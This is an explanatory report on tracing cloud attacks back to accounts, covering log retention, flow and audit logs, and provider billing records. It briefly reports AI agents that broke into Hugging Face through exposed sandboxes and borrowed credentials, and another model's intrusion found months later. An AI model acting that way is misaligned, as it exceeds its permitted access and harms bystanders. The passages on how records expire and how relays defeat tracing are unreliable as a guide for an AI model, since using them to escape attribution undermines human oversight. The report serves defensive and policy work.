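# Tracing a cloud workload to an account after the fact: log retention and short-lived machines

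## What does it take to trace a workload to an account?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers in their data centers over the internet and charge customers for what they use. Each customer has an account, the record under which the provider rents out and bills its machines. A workload is a task that runs on those machines, such as training an AI model, serving a website or sending spam. Attribution means linking observed activity to the account that ran it, and then to the person or company behind that account. Providers' abuse teams do this routinely, but it is harder when an investigation starts late, because providers and customers delete many of the relevant records on a schedule and a rented machine may exist for only a few minutes.

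Suppose an intruder breaks into a company's servers on the 11th of the month. The company finds the traces, spends some days cleaning up, and on the 21st tells a cloud provider that the attack came from one of the provider's internet addresses at 02:14 on the 11th. Can the provider still work out which customer was using that address?

### From an address to a name

To get from that report to a name, the investigator has to link the address and time to a network interface, the interface to a machine or a shared gateway, the machine to an account, and the account to a real person or company.

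An IP address alone does little to identify the account. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, an ordinary public address on EC2, Amazon's service for renting machines, comes from a common pool, isn't tied to the customer's account, and returns to the pool when the machine releases it. By the 21st, another customer may have the address. Customers can also reserve a longer-lasting address, but they may move it between machines, according to AWS's *Elastic IP address concepts and rules*, so the investigator still needs to know when the address was used to find the machine.

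Providers therefore ask victims for specific details. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* list the date, time and time zone, the source addresses and ports, the targets, and log extracts that show how long and how intense the activity was. Google's abuse form requires the source address, date and time zone. If a victim gives the wrong time zone, the reported time will be hours off, and a different customer may have held the address then.

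The next step is to identify the machine. An instance is a rented virtual machine, a computer defined in software that shares physical hardware with others and has its own identifier, the instance ID. This step is short if the interface belongs to a single instance. But the interface may belong to a shared gateway, which lets many machines reach the internet through one public address and rewrites the sender's address and port on the way out. The victim then sees only the gateway. To find the machine behind it, the investigator needs a record from the inner side of the gateway, and the port number in the victim's log may be the only way to distinguish one machine's traffic from another's.

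One such record is the flow log, which summarizes network connections without their content. A sample line in AWS's documentation contains an account number, an interface, two addresses, ports 34892 and 22, 54 packets, 8,855 bytes, start and end times 112 seconds apart, and the word ACCEPT. Port 22 is the usual one for remote logins, so the line records a connection to a login service but not what anyone typed. The default format has no instance ID. Customers who want one must choose a custom format, which can also include the gateway through which traffic left and labels on the workload, as AWS's *How do I use VPC Flow Logs tag and next hop fields* explains. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, fields that do not come straight from the packet header are best-effort approximations and may be missing or wrong.

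A victim who also rents cloud machines may have no address to report for the attacker without the right logs. In *A Primer on Cloud Logging for Incident Response* (2022), the security firm TrustedSec warns that flow logs behind a load balancer (a device that spreads incoming traffic over several machines) do not contain the attacker's public address. It advises collecting the load balancer's own logs as well.

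The link from instance to account looks strong, because a provider must know which account a machine belongs to in order to bill for it. The customer's audit log can also supply this link. It records management actions in an account, such as who started or deleted a machine and when.

Cloud providers do trace addresses to accounts. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, Amazon's Trust & Safety team uses several factors to determine who owns a reported resource, including the address that was active at the time of the reported activity. AWS must therefore keep some history of who held which address, but the FAQs don't include a figure for how far back it goes. Google is more guarded, saying only that it may forward a report "if we are able to identify" the customer. Neither process gives the victim a name. AWS tells the customer about the report but does not disclose customer information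 to the person who made it, so a victim who wants a name will normally need the police or a court.

Tracing a workload to an account may still give the wrong name. An account's contact details and means of payment are only as reliable as the provider's checks. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which impose a duty to verify who a customer is, would improve those checks but would not help when someone else has taken over a verified customer's machine. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* lists takeover by outsiders, overly permissive access settings and unpatched software as ways a customer's instance becomes a source of abuse. AWS has also published, on its security blog, the audit-log trail of an intruder who had harvested credentials from a customer. The log shows a failed attempt to create a new user at 15:53:49 and, less than six minutes later, a successful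 sign-in to the management console without a second factor. In such a case the audit log leads to the customer's own credentials, and the investigator has to notice that the wrong person was using them.

### Machines that last minutes

Much cloud work runs on short-lived resources, unlike the machine in the simple case. A spot instance, which some providers call preemptible, is spare capacity that the provider rents out at a discount and can take back at short notice. A container is a packaged program that shares a machine with others and often runs for minutes or less, so an instance ID may lead to a machine that ran dozens of containers within the hour. A serverless job is code that the provider runs on request, on machines the customer never sees. The customer has no instance of its own, and the traffic may leave through an address that many customers share. In that case, the provider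 can name the account only if it recorded whose code was using the address at that moment.

It also matters who holds a record. Customer-side logs, such as flow logs, sit in the customer's account, and the customer decides whether to turn them on and how long to keep them. An investigator who suspects the customer therefore cannot count on finding them. The provider keeps provider-side records for its own purposes, such as billing or maintenance. The address history behind Amazon's abuse notices must be of this kind, since Amazon can send a notice to a customer who has logged nothing.

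### Which account, which machine, which program

Finding out who was behind an attack from the cloud usually means answering three questions: which account rented the machine, which machine carried out the attack, and what program was running. An investigator can identify the account from a billing record without learning what program ran, or identify the program from its behavior in a victim's log without learning who paid for the machine.

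Over the weekend of July 11, 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running untrusted code. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which AI model was behind them.

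Part of the trail led to Modal, a cloud company that rents out such sandboxes. The environment there belonged to one customer's application, according to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*. It was open to the internet without a login, and it compiled and ran any code sent to it. Modal evidently knew whose account it was, but the account holder had no part in the attack beyond leaving the environment exposed.

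On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier without knowing who was responsible, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that Hugging Face learned who was responsible roughly ten days after the intrusion. OpenAI later added that its models had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts at four services. One of these accounts served as a relay for outgoing traffic, so an investigator who traced the relay to its account would have reached another bystander.

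Even perfect records at Modal would have identified only the machine and the account holder, who was not the person who sent the code. The application's own log of who sent it the code, if it kept one, might have provided an earlier address and time. Investigators would then have to trace the same four links again, using records from a different company with its own deletion schedule.

### When a link survives

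The investigation lag is the time between the activity and the first request for records about it, which is ten days in the plain case. A retention window is how long someone keeps a record before deleting it. A link can still be made only if at least one record that establishes it has a retention window longer than the lag.

Let *L* be the lag, and for each link in the chain, let *W* be the longest retention window among the records that could establish that link. The chain holds only if *L* is smaller than the smallest *W*. If only one record can establish a link, its window limits the whole chain, even if all the other records last longer.

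Suppose, for example, that a provider keeps its address history for 90 days, its billing records for years, and its flow logs for 7 days. Ten days after an attack from an instance with its own public address, the provider can still use the address history to find the interface and the billing records to find the account, so it doesn't need the flow logs. If the attack went out through the customer's own gateway, the provider can still identify the account that owns the gateway, but the flow logs that would have identified the machine behind it are gone. If the attack went out through a gateway shared by many customers, and the only record of who was using it was also kept for 7 days, the provider can't identify the account either.

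A record needed for the trace may have been written long before the attack. If the machine had been running for sixty days when it attacked, then ten days after the attack the audit-log entry for its launch is seventy days old. The trace also needs the attacking machine's address from the victim's logs, and a company that deletes its logs after a week no longer has that address by day ten. A preservation order is a legal demand to keep existing records while the authorities prepare a request for their disclosure. It can't recover records that have already been deleted.

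The lag can be much longer than ten days. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found test transcripts that led it to an intrusion one of its models had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but anyone starting from an address and a time would have needed every record linking that address to an account to be kept for about seven months.

### Doubt about the culprit in an AI emergency

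A late answer is mostly a nuisance when the workload is a phishing page, but it is a bigger problem for a government that has to choose a response to an attack before it knows who is attacking. RAND, an American policy research organization, simulated this situation in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise over two months from spring 2025. Each run took two hours and had between 11 and 14 players, 50 in all, who played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

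In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and were taking control of factories, and their motives were unknown.

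In every run, the players argued over the most likely culprit, and the response they wanted depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the response might be a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation.

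The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included hardening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data center requires only knowing where the machines are, so a trace that reaches only the machine is still useful. For other responses, the players wanted a reliable way to find an AI agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an attack. They expected the government to depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for much of this information.

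The players dwelt on attribution partly because of the game's design. The first turn withheld the culprit and put attribution on the agenda, and the second turn gave the answer, so the players never had to trace anything. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs may be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would better test whether a fast answer improves decisions. The conflict between the responses is stronger evidence because it follows from the options themselves, and a real cabinet would face the same conflict.

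A week of game time was also generous. The Hugging Face answer took about ten days, and it came from a developer that identified its own models. In a real emergency, some of the delay would come before anyone asked for records. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. It recommended that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. Without a threshold, nobody requests logs until someone decides that the incident is serious, and the days spent deciding add to the delay.

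## Which logs are kept by default, and which does the customer choose?

The three largest cloud providers, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, keep an audit log for every customer by default. Other logs, such as records of network connections or of which data a program read, usually exist only if the customer, who may also be the suspect, turned them on beforehand.

### What each provider keeps

AWS turns on its audit log, CloudTrail, when a customer opens an account. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, the customer can search and download the past 90 days of management events but can't alter them, and settings for the account's other logs don't affect them. Azure also deletes entries in its equivalent, the Activity Log, after 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, which describes this log as the only place that stores who created a resource. Customers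 can't disable or filter Google's equivalent, the Admin Activity log, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Google Cloud keeps it for a fixed 400 days.

In a case like Anthropic's, where about seven months passed between the intrusion and its discovery, the default audit logs at AWS and Azure, kept for 90 days, would have expired. Google's, kept for 400 days, would have had about six months left.

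The optional logs cover what happens on and between the machines. Besides flow logs, they include data-access logs, which record who read or changed stored data, such as a file or a database row. They also include DNS query logs, which list the internet names a machine looked up and can hint at what its software was doing. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run containers across a group of machines, has optional logs for its control plane, the part that takes instructions. These record who told Kubernetes to run what.

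| Log | On by default? | Default retention | Longest retention | Who can switch it off? | What it helps to link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail event history | Yes | 90 days | 90 days; no fixed limit for the customer's own copy | No customer can | Machine to account and login |
| AWS data events | No | None | No fixed limit | The customer | Login to the data it used |
| AWS flow logs | No | Customer sets it | No fixed limit | The customer | Connection to interface and account; gateway to machine |
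| AWS DNS query logs | No | Customer sets it | No fixed limit | The customer | Machine to the kind of program on it |
| AWS Kubernetes control-plane logs | No | Customer sets it | Customer sets it | The customer | Container to the login that started it |
| Azure Activity Log | Yes | 90 days | 12 years, if the customer exports it | No customer can | Machine to account and creator |
| Azure resource logs (data access) | No | None | Depends on where the customer stores them | The customer | Login to the data it used |
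| Azure virtual network flow logs | No | Customer sets it | Indefinite | The customer | Connection to machine |
| Google Admin Activity log | Yes | 400 days | 400 days; 3,650 for the customer's own copy | No customer can | Machine to account and login |
| Google Data Access logs | No, except for the BigQuery database | 30 days | 3,650 days | The customer | Login to the data it used |
| Google flow logs | No | 30 days | 3,650 days | The customer | Connection to machine |

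A search of AWS's default event history covers one account in one region (a geographic group of data centers) and can filter on only one attribute besides time. An investigator at a company with fifty accounts, each using four regions, would need 200 searches to look for one login. Google records changes made by its own systems in a separate System Event log, which it also keeps for 400 days. This log matters when a group of machines grows automatically with demand, because no user ordered the new machines.

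Azure is replacing its older flow logs, which attach to sets of firewall rules called network security groups. According to Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups*, customers haven't been able to create new ones since June 30, 2025. On September 30, 2027, Microsoft will delete the settings that produce them, but not the records already in storage. Customers who haven't moved to the newer virtual network flow logs by then will stop recording connections, even if they never chose to stop. Customers can set the retention period for the newer logs to as long as 365 days, according to the security company Trend Micro, or to zero to keep them indefinitely, according to Tenable, another security company.

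### The record of a machine launch

AWS's *Amazon EC2 example two* contains a full audit-log entry for a machine launch on November 5, 2014. The entry shows that the user Alice, in account 111122223333, called RunInstances, the command that starts a machine, at 21:35:27 UTC. It also lists the ID of the access key used for the request, the address the request came from, the machine's size and the disk image it started from. The entry includes AWS's reply, which contains the new instance ID, i-81e2f56c, and a launch time one second after the request.

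This is strong evidence that someone used Alice's credentials to rent that machine in that account, but not that Alice did it, as we saw in the case of the harvested credentials in the previous section. The source address may help, since an address that Alice has never used points to an intruder. But when one of Amazon's own services made the request, the field contains only a service's name, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. Many logins also go through a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. According to SC Media's *Risk Advisory*, an entry shows which role was used but not whether someone stole the credentials behind it. Investigators have to look for signs of theft in the records of the customer's login system.

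The sample entry has no public address for the machine. Its list of network interfaces is empty, and the machine's state is still "pending". A 2022 launch entry in Classmethod's *Please tell me how to configure event patterns to detect CloudTrail events* includes the machine's private address and network, which an investigator could look up in the flow logs, but the victim saw the public address. AWS tells customers who want to know who launched a machine to find its instance ID first. So the launch entry is useful to someone who already knows which machine to look for, but someone who has only the address from a victim's log can't use it to find the entry.

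Google's audit logs can sometimes tie a machine's external address to a login. When a machine with its own external address calls one of Google's services, the log entry for that call lists the address as the caller. This helps only if the attacking machine made such a call around the time of the attack and the log covers that type of call. If the machine has no external address and belongs to a different organization from the one whose resource it called, Google replaces the caller's address in the entry with a generic label.

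The launch entry contains little information about what ran. The disk image may be a standard operating system that many customers use. The machine type is more useful for identifying AI workloads, because a request for eight graphics processors rules out a small website, but it doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or serving one.

If the launch entry has expired, later entries may still contain the machine's ID. In AWS's sample, two entries from 8 and 20 seconds after the launch contain the same instance ID, because the machine had an encrypted disk and EC2 had to get permission to use the key. If a machine ran for months, an entry from its last weeks can still connect it to the account after the launch entry has expired.

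### The record of a connection

AWS's *Flow log record examples* includes a record of a connection from a customer's machine to S3, Amazon's file-storage service. The customer had chosen a custom format with extra fields.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and interface | 123456789012 and an interface ID | Whose network interface it was | Who was using the account |
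| Instance ID (custom format) | i-0c50d5961bcb2d47b | Which machine it was | Which program on the machine |
| Source address | 10.0.0.71 | The machine's private address | The public address that the other side saw |
| Destination | 52.95.128.179, port 80 | Where the traffic went | What the machine asked for |
| Source port | 34210 | A number to compare with the other side's log | The match, if a gateway rewrote the port |
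| Packets and bytes | 7 and 471 | How much data the machine sent | The content |
| Start and end | 03:28:12 and 03:29:09 UTC on March 26, 2021 | The time, to within about a minute | The exact second of any packet |
| Connection flags (custom format) | 3 | The machine opened the connection | Why it did so |
| Action | ACCEPT | The network rules let the traffic through | Whether the request succeeded |

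The source address is the main obstacle to matching a flow log with a victim's log. According to AWS, a flow log always lists an interface's private address for ordinary IPv4 traffic, even if the machine also has a public one. The victim's log contains the public address, so an investigator has to match the logs using the fields they share, which are the victim's address, the ports and the time.

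A shared gateway makes this harder. In another of AWS's examples, a machine at 10.0.1.5 reaches the outside host 203.0.113.5 through a gateway at 10.0.0.220. In the default format, the gateway's flow log would list the traffic from the machine to the gateway and the traffic from the gateway to the outside host on separate lines. If twenty machines were using the gateway in that minute, the investigator would have to pair the lines by time and size. A custom format that adds each packet's original addresses solves this. So does a flow log on the machine's own interface, which has the machine and the outside host on the same line.

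AWS announced the custom fields for workload labels and gateways in June 2026, in *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata*. Customers who already had flow logs have to create a new one to get these fields, because the format of an existing flow log can't be changed, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*. The customer also writes the labels, so a suspect's labels could be false.

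A missing record is weak evidence that no connection took place. AWS marks an interval as SKIPDATA when it lacked the capacity to record the traffic, and one mark can represent several missing connections. Google records only a sample of connections. According to SigNoz, a company that sells monitoring software, the customer can set the sampling rate, and the default is 50%. A brief connection to a victim may therefore go unrecorded even in an account with flow logs on.

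### Expired entries do not come back

After discovering an attack, a customer can lengthen the retention window or turn on more logging, but this only helps with later events. AWS states that customers can see management events older than 90 days only if they set up a trail before the activity took place. A trail copies events to the customer's own storage.

In the earlier example, the launch entry was 70 days old when the report arrived, so AWS or Azure would keep it for only 20 more days. Setting up a trail that day would not preserve the entry, but downloading the event history would. AWS allows up to 200,000 events in one file. With the customer's cooperation, an investigator should therefore ask for a download of the existing entries before asking for better logging.

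Google customers can likewise copy existing entries to separate storage. But raising the 30-day default to a year on day 40 doesn't restore an entry from day 1. Google also won't store an entry older than the retention period, even if someone resends a saved copy.

A new flow log records only traffic that passes after its creation. TrustedSec still advises responders to turn flow logs on at the start of an incident, because the attacker may be active. The new logs can identify a machine that is attacking now, but not one that stopped ten days ago.

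### Why the detailed logs are optional

Flow logs take up a lot of space. A default AWS record is about 115 characters long, and on AWS's newer hardware each record covers at most a minute of traffic. If a machine has 1,000 active flows and AWS writes one record a minute for each, that makes 1.44 million records a day, which take up about 165 megabytes, or about 5 gigabytes a month. A thousand such machines would produce about 15 terabytes in 90 days.

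Providers charge by volume for many of these records. Microsoft gives customers 5 gigabytes of flow logs a month for free, which this one busy machine would use up if Azure's records were as compact. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, customers get one copy of management events free, apart from the cost of storing it, but pay extra for data events, which AWS describes as often high-volume. Google says it leaves Data Access logs off because of their size. Its customers can also drop descriptive fields from flow logs to save on storage, according to Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records*. Dropping them makes an investigation harder, because they often link a connection to a particular workload.

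Providers also leave these logs to customers because the two share responsibility for security. AWS's *SEC04-BP01 Configure service and application logging* recommends flow logs and DNS query logs, but leaves customers to choose which logs to collect, turn them on and set how long to keep them. It lists both deleting logs too soon and storing every type of log just in case as mistakes. AWS says customers generally keep three months to a year of logs ready to search and retain logs for up to seven years, but it doesn't say what sample these figures come from.

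This division makes sense when a company is defending its own systems, since it knows which ones matter and suffers if it chooses badly. It works less well when the customer's machine attacks someone else. The victim then needs the logs but had no say in whether they were kept, and the customer who saved money by leaving them off bears little of the harm.

### How many customers turn them on

*A Real-World Look at AWS Best Practices* (2021) reports the settings of 1,143 AWS accounts on January 24, 2021. The accounts belonged to several hundred organizations, all customers of Netskope, the security company that published the report. Of the 11,101 private networks in those accounts, 9,015 (81.2%) had no flow logs of any kind, but only 39 accounts (3.4%) lacked a trail covering every region.

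The 81% figure is nearly six years old, and adoption may have changed since. Netskope also sells a product that checks cloud settings, so it benefits from a high number of failures. Customers of a security company may be more careful than average, which would bias the figure the other way.

Netskope counted networks rather than machines or accounts, which matters more than either bias. The accounts it studied had almost ten networks each. AWS creates a default network in each region for new accounts, so many of the 11,101 networks were probably empty, and a company has little reason to log an empty network. The share of working machines without flow logs could therefore be well below 81%.

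The contrast between trails and flow logs is more reliable than either number, since both come from the same accounts. These customers nearly always kept an extended audit log but mostly did without flow logs. Price is a likely reason, because customers pay only for storage on the first copy of management events. If so, an investigator who asks an ordinary, cooperative company will often learn who started a machine but not what it connected to.

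AWS now lets customers set company-wide rules that switch on data events, DNS query logs and Kubernetes control-plane logs for existing and new resources. Customers no longer have to configure each resource separately, but they still pay for the logs.

### When the suspect holds the logs

Average adoption is a reasonable guide when the account holder is a bystander, like the Modal customer whose exposed environment the Hugging Face attacker used. A bystander probably has ordinary settings and good reason to cooperate. A customer who rents machines to cause harm is less likely to match the average, because they have no reason to pay for evidence against themselves. They can also refuse to hand over any logs that exist.

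An intruder in a bystander's account can cause the same loss. SC Media warns that if a company stores its logs inside the account they cover, an attacker with enough permissions can change or delete them. But neither customers nor intruders can edit the default audit log. Deleting a trail is a management action, so the event history will show for 90 days that someone deleted it and when. AWS also offers signed checksums that show whether anyone has altered a file in the customer's own copy. In Netskope's data, 18.2% of trails had this check turned off.

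On AWS, a company's central account can set up a trail that logs activity in all its other accounts, whose users can see the trail but can't change or delete it. If the company suspects one team or a stolen login, it still has an intact audit log. This doesn't help when the suspect runs the whole organization or has a standalone account.

When one AWS account uses a resource that belongs to another, CloudTrail sends a log entry to both. In AWS's example, Bob uses an encryption key that belongs to Alice, who has a different account, and Alice's entry shows that Bob used it. A victim whose data is on AWS may therefore have the intruder's account number in a log that the intruder can't change or delete. This works only for requests made through AWS's own interfaces with the intruder's own credentials. An ordinary network connection, such as a login attempt on port 22, produces no such entry.

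A provider can also produce the detailed records without the customer's logs. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, reads its own streams of flow, DNS and Kubernetes data, so flow data can exist for an account whose own flow logs are off. However, GuardDuty is optional, and its alerts go to the customer who turned it on.

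## What does the provider record for itself?

Even if a customer turns off every optional log, the provider still creates records when it signs up and bills the customer, connects the customer's machines to its network, and keeps them running. The customer can't switch these records off. A provider would be unable to identify the account behind an attack only if it never made the necessary records or had already deleted them. Outsiders know a fair amount about which records providers make, but much less about how long providers keep them.

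### What providers collect

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) sorted the data that cloud providers can hold into five categories. They wanted to know whether providers could help governments enforce rules on advanced AI, and they argue that the law should require providers to keep some of this data. They drew on the privacy policies of six companies, other public information, and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The last column of this table applies their categories to tracing an attack.

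| Data | Examples | Did providers collect it in early 2024? | Could a customer disguise it? | What it adds to a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, addresses the customer connects from | Yes | Much of it | The person or company behind the account |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Barely, if at all | What the account rented, and when |
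| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between linked machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | The kind of work, and which machines worked together |
| Machine measurements | How busy the AI chips and their memory are | Some did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | The kind of work, in more detail |
| Workload contents | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable | The program itself |

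Billing data is the hardest to fake because the provider measures it, while customers enter much of their own information. A provider's records therefore link a machine to an account more reliably than they link an account to a person.

The interviewees, from both large and small providers, told the researchers that they often already collected cluster and machine measurements to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Only six interviews were held, and companies willing to discuss regulation with researchers may keep better records than others. But Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have also published research based on such measurements, so at least these large providers collect them.

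The table leaves out two records that matter for tracing an attack, because Heim and colleagues were interested in AI training. One is the history of which machine held which public address. The customer information lists only the addresses customers use to connect to the provider, such as those of a home or office connection. These may help police find the person behind an account, but they aren't the addresses a victim sees.

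The table also omits placement, the record of which physical server hosted which instance. A power meter measures a server or a rack of servers, so to find out whose job caused a surge in power use, a provider has to look up whose instances were running on that hardware at the time. If it kept power readings for a year but placement records for only a month, two months after a surge it could tell only that somebody had run a large job.

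A provider needs to know its current address assignments to deliver traffic, and its current placements to manage its servers. It doesn't need past assignments or placements for either purpose. AWS's abuse notices show that the company keeps some address history, but there is no similar public evidence for placement.

Later research hasn't added much on this point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and gives providers' metadata and billing records the highest of its four feasibility ratings, "currently deployable". This rating relies largely on Heim and colleagues' findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Ansari adds that each provider's records cover only its own customers, and that none cover machines companies run on their own premises.

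### How long they keep it

The largest providers publish some retention periods. Those below come from AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025), Google Cloud's privacy notice effective April 8, 2026, and Microsoft's security documents, including *Secure Future Initiative actions aligned to CSRB* (2024).

| Record | Published period | Minimum or maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: payments and billing | Typically at least five years | Minimum |
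| Google Cloud: most other data about customers and their usage | Up to 180 days | Maximum |
| Google Cloud: data for investigating fraud and abuse | Can be over a year | Neither |
| AWS: account, payment and usage data | As long as AWS needs it | Neither |
| AWS: a European customer's content after the account closes | Up to 90 days | Maximum |
| Microsoft: security logs | At least two years (a goal) | Minimum |
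| Microsoft 365: internal audit logs | At least a year for most, 90 days or longer for some | Minimum |
| Address history, placement, and power and network measurements | No separate period from AWS or Google Cloud | Neither |

Privacy notices are an awkward source here because they are written to assure customers that a company won't keep personal information for too long, while an investigator needs to know whether a record will still exist. Google could delete a record after ten days and still comply with "up to 180 days".

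After seven months, as in Anthropic's case, Google's 180-day limit would have passed for most usage data, but the payment records would still exist.

When Google has reason to suspect fraud or abuse, it keeps data for longer, usually including IP addresses and logs of how the customer used the service. A prompt abuse report may therefore save records that Google would otherwise delete, even before the police get involved. A victim who investigates internally for three weeks before telling the provider loses some of this protection.

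AWS doesn't say how long it keeps account data, but it usually keeps a copy of the old version when a customer updates or deletes account information. A suspect who changes the name on an account after an attack will therefore probably not erase the earlier one. Closing the account destroys more evidence, because AWS deletes a European customer's content within about 90 days of closure, presumably including any logs the customer stored there. AWS may keep contact details, invoices and records of misuse for longer, but it doesn't specify how long.

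Microsoft's goal of keeping security logs for at least two years is the most useful commitment for investigators, because it sets a minimum. The company announced it in May 2024 in response to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks. By September 2024 Microsoft had set a two-year retention period for the audit logs of its identity systems, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the Secure Future Initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Most of the program was therefore unfinished, and Microsoft may not yet keep every security log for two years. It is also unclear whether these logs include the history of which Azure customer held which address.

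Even a record that survives may not contain the customer's name. In the internal logs of Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft replaces customer and user identifiers with hashes, which are codes computed from the identifiers that are hard to reverse. If the same identifier always produces the same code, Microsoft could still check whether a record belongs to a particular customer by computing that customer's code. This is easy if it already has a suspect, but takes more work otherwise. Azure's logs may work differently.

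Some records never reach storage. For more than two weeks in September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software stopped it from uploading some log data, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs*. The gaps affected several products, including Entra, Microsoft's login service.

Less is known about the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Heim and colleagues read the 2022 privacy policies of three of them, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda, and found that they collected much the same kinds of customer information as the large providers. But the researchers' table gives no retention periods for any company, so an investigator who traces an AI workload to one of these companies should ask about retention in the first phone call.

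### What a bill can and can't show

Billing records are the most likely to survive. They can usually show what type of machine an account rented, in which region, and when. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand machines in units of seconds to hours, and reserved machines in units of days to months. A bill for a month's reservation shows that the account had a machine available at 02:14 on the 11th, but not whether the machine was doing anything. No major provider had published exactly how it measures and invoices usage.

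If the attack at 02:14 came from a small, ordinary machine, the provider could list every account that was paying for such a machine in that region at that time, even after deleting its address history. But the list might contain 50,000 accounts. Providers also meter the data going in and out of their data centers, and sometimes charge for it. If the intruder copied two terabytes from the victim, the provider could look for accounts that received about that much at the time, assuming it had kept hourly figures. A few thousand login attempts would produce too little traffic to stand out.

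The list of possible accounts is much shorter for a large AI job. Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Very few customers rent that many chips, so the bill alone would almost be enough to identify the account. An AI agent that had escaped its developer's control and was running on one server with eight such chips would be harder to find, because the hardware would rule out most customers but might still leave hundreds.

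A provider is most likely to be able to name the account behind the biggest AI training runs, which are the main concern of most proposals for monitoring computing power. It is less likely to manage this for a small job on common hardware, which can still do a lot of damage. The thousands of short-lived sandboxes in the Hugging Face attack would not have stood out on a bill.

Billing data also doesn't show what program ran. Power and network measurements can give a rough idea, if the provider kept them. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic to the internet. In one test on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, software trained on such measurements distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy.

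Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers mostly generated the test data by running the workloads themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Even if it did, a 5% error rate among 2,000 suspect accounts would mean about 100 wrong labels, and an investigator might be looking for just one account. A customer may also disguise a workload. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested classifiers on disguised workloads, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use.

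### Encryption hides the program, not the customer

Providers have good commercial reasons not to know what their customers run. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, the company designed Nitro, the hardware and software that runs its rented machines, so that its own operators can't access customers' workloads. Customers can also encrypt stored data with keys that AWS doesn't have. AWS answers legal requests only where it is technically able to, so police with a valid warrant for that data might receive only an unreadable copy.

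Confidential computing extends this protection to data in use. The customer's code and data sit in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner can't look into. Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel support this, and cloud providers increasingly offer it.

Neither technology hides the account, because the provider still has to bill the customer, assign an address and carry the traffic. The provider can also measure a machine's power use and its traffic with other machines without access to the software running on it. More detailed measurements, such as the number of operations on each chip, may require privileged software on the machine, so the provider is more likely to lose access to them.

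An investigator may therefore identify the account but be unable to tell whether an AI agent or a human with ordinary hacking tools used it. This difference mattered a great deal to the players in RAND's exercise.

Confidential computing could help an innocent customer. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use it to prove which data or model a workload used without revealing anything else. These techniques were still unproven in commercial use when the researchers wrote, and a suspect would have little reason to volunteer such proof.

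### Could a provider really be unable to name the account?

A large provider can very probably name the account if the attacking machine had its own public address and the victim reports the attack within a few days. AWS does this whenever it sends a customer an abuse notice. After several months, the provider's ability to do so depends mainly on how long it keeps records of which account held which address, and neither AWS nor Google Cloud specifies this in its privacy notice. It is therefore plausible that a provider couldn't name the account by then, but there isn't enough published information to confirm this.

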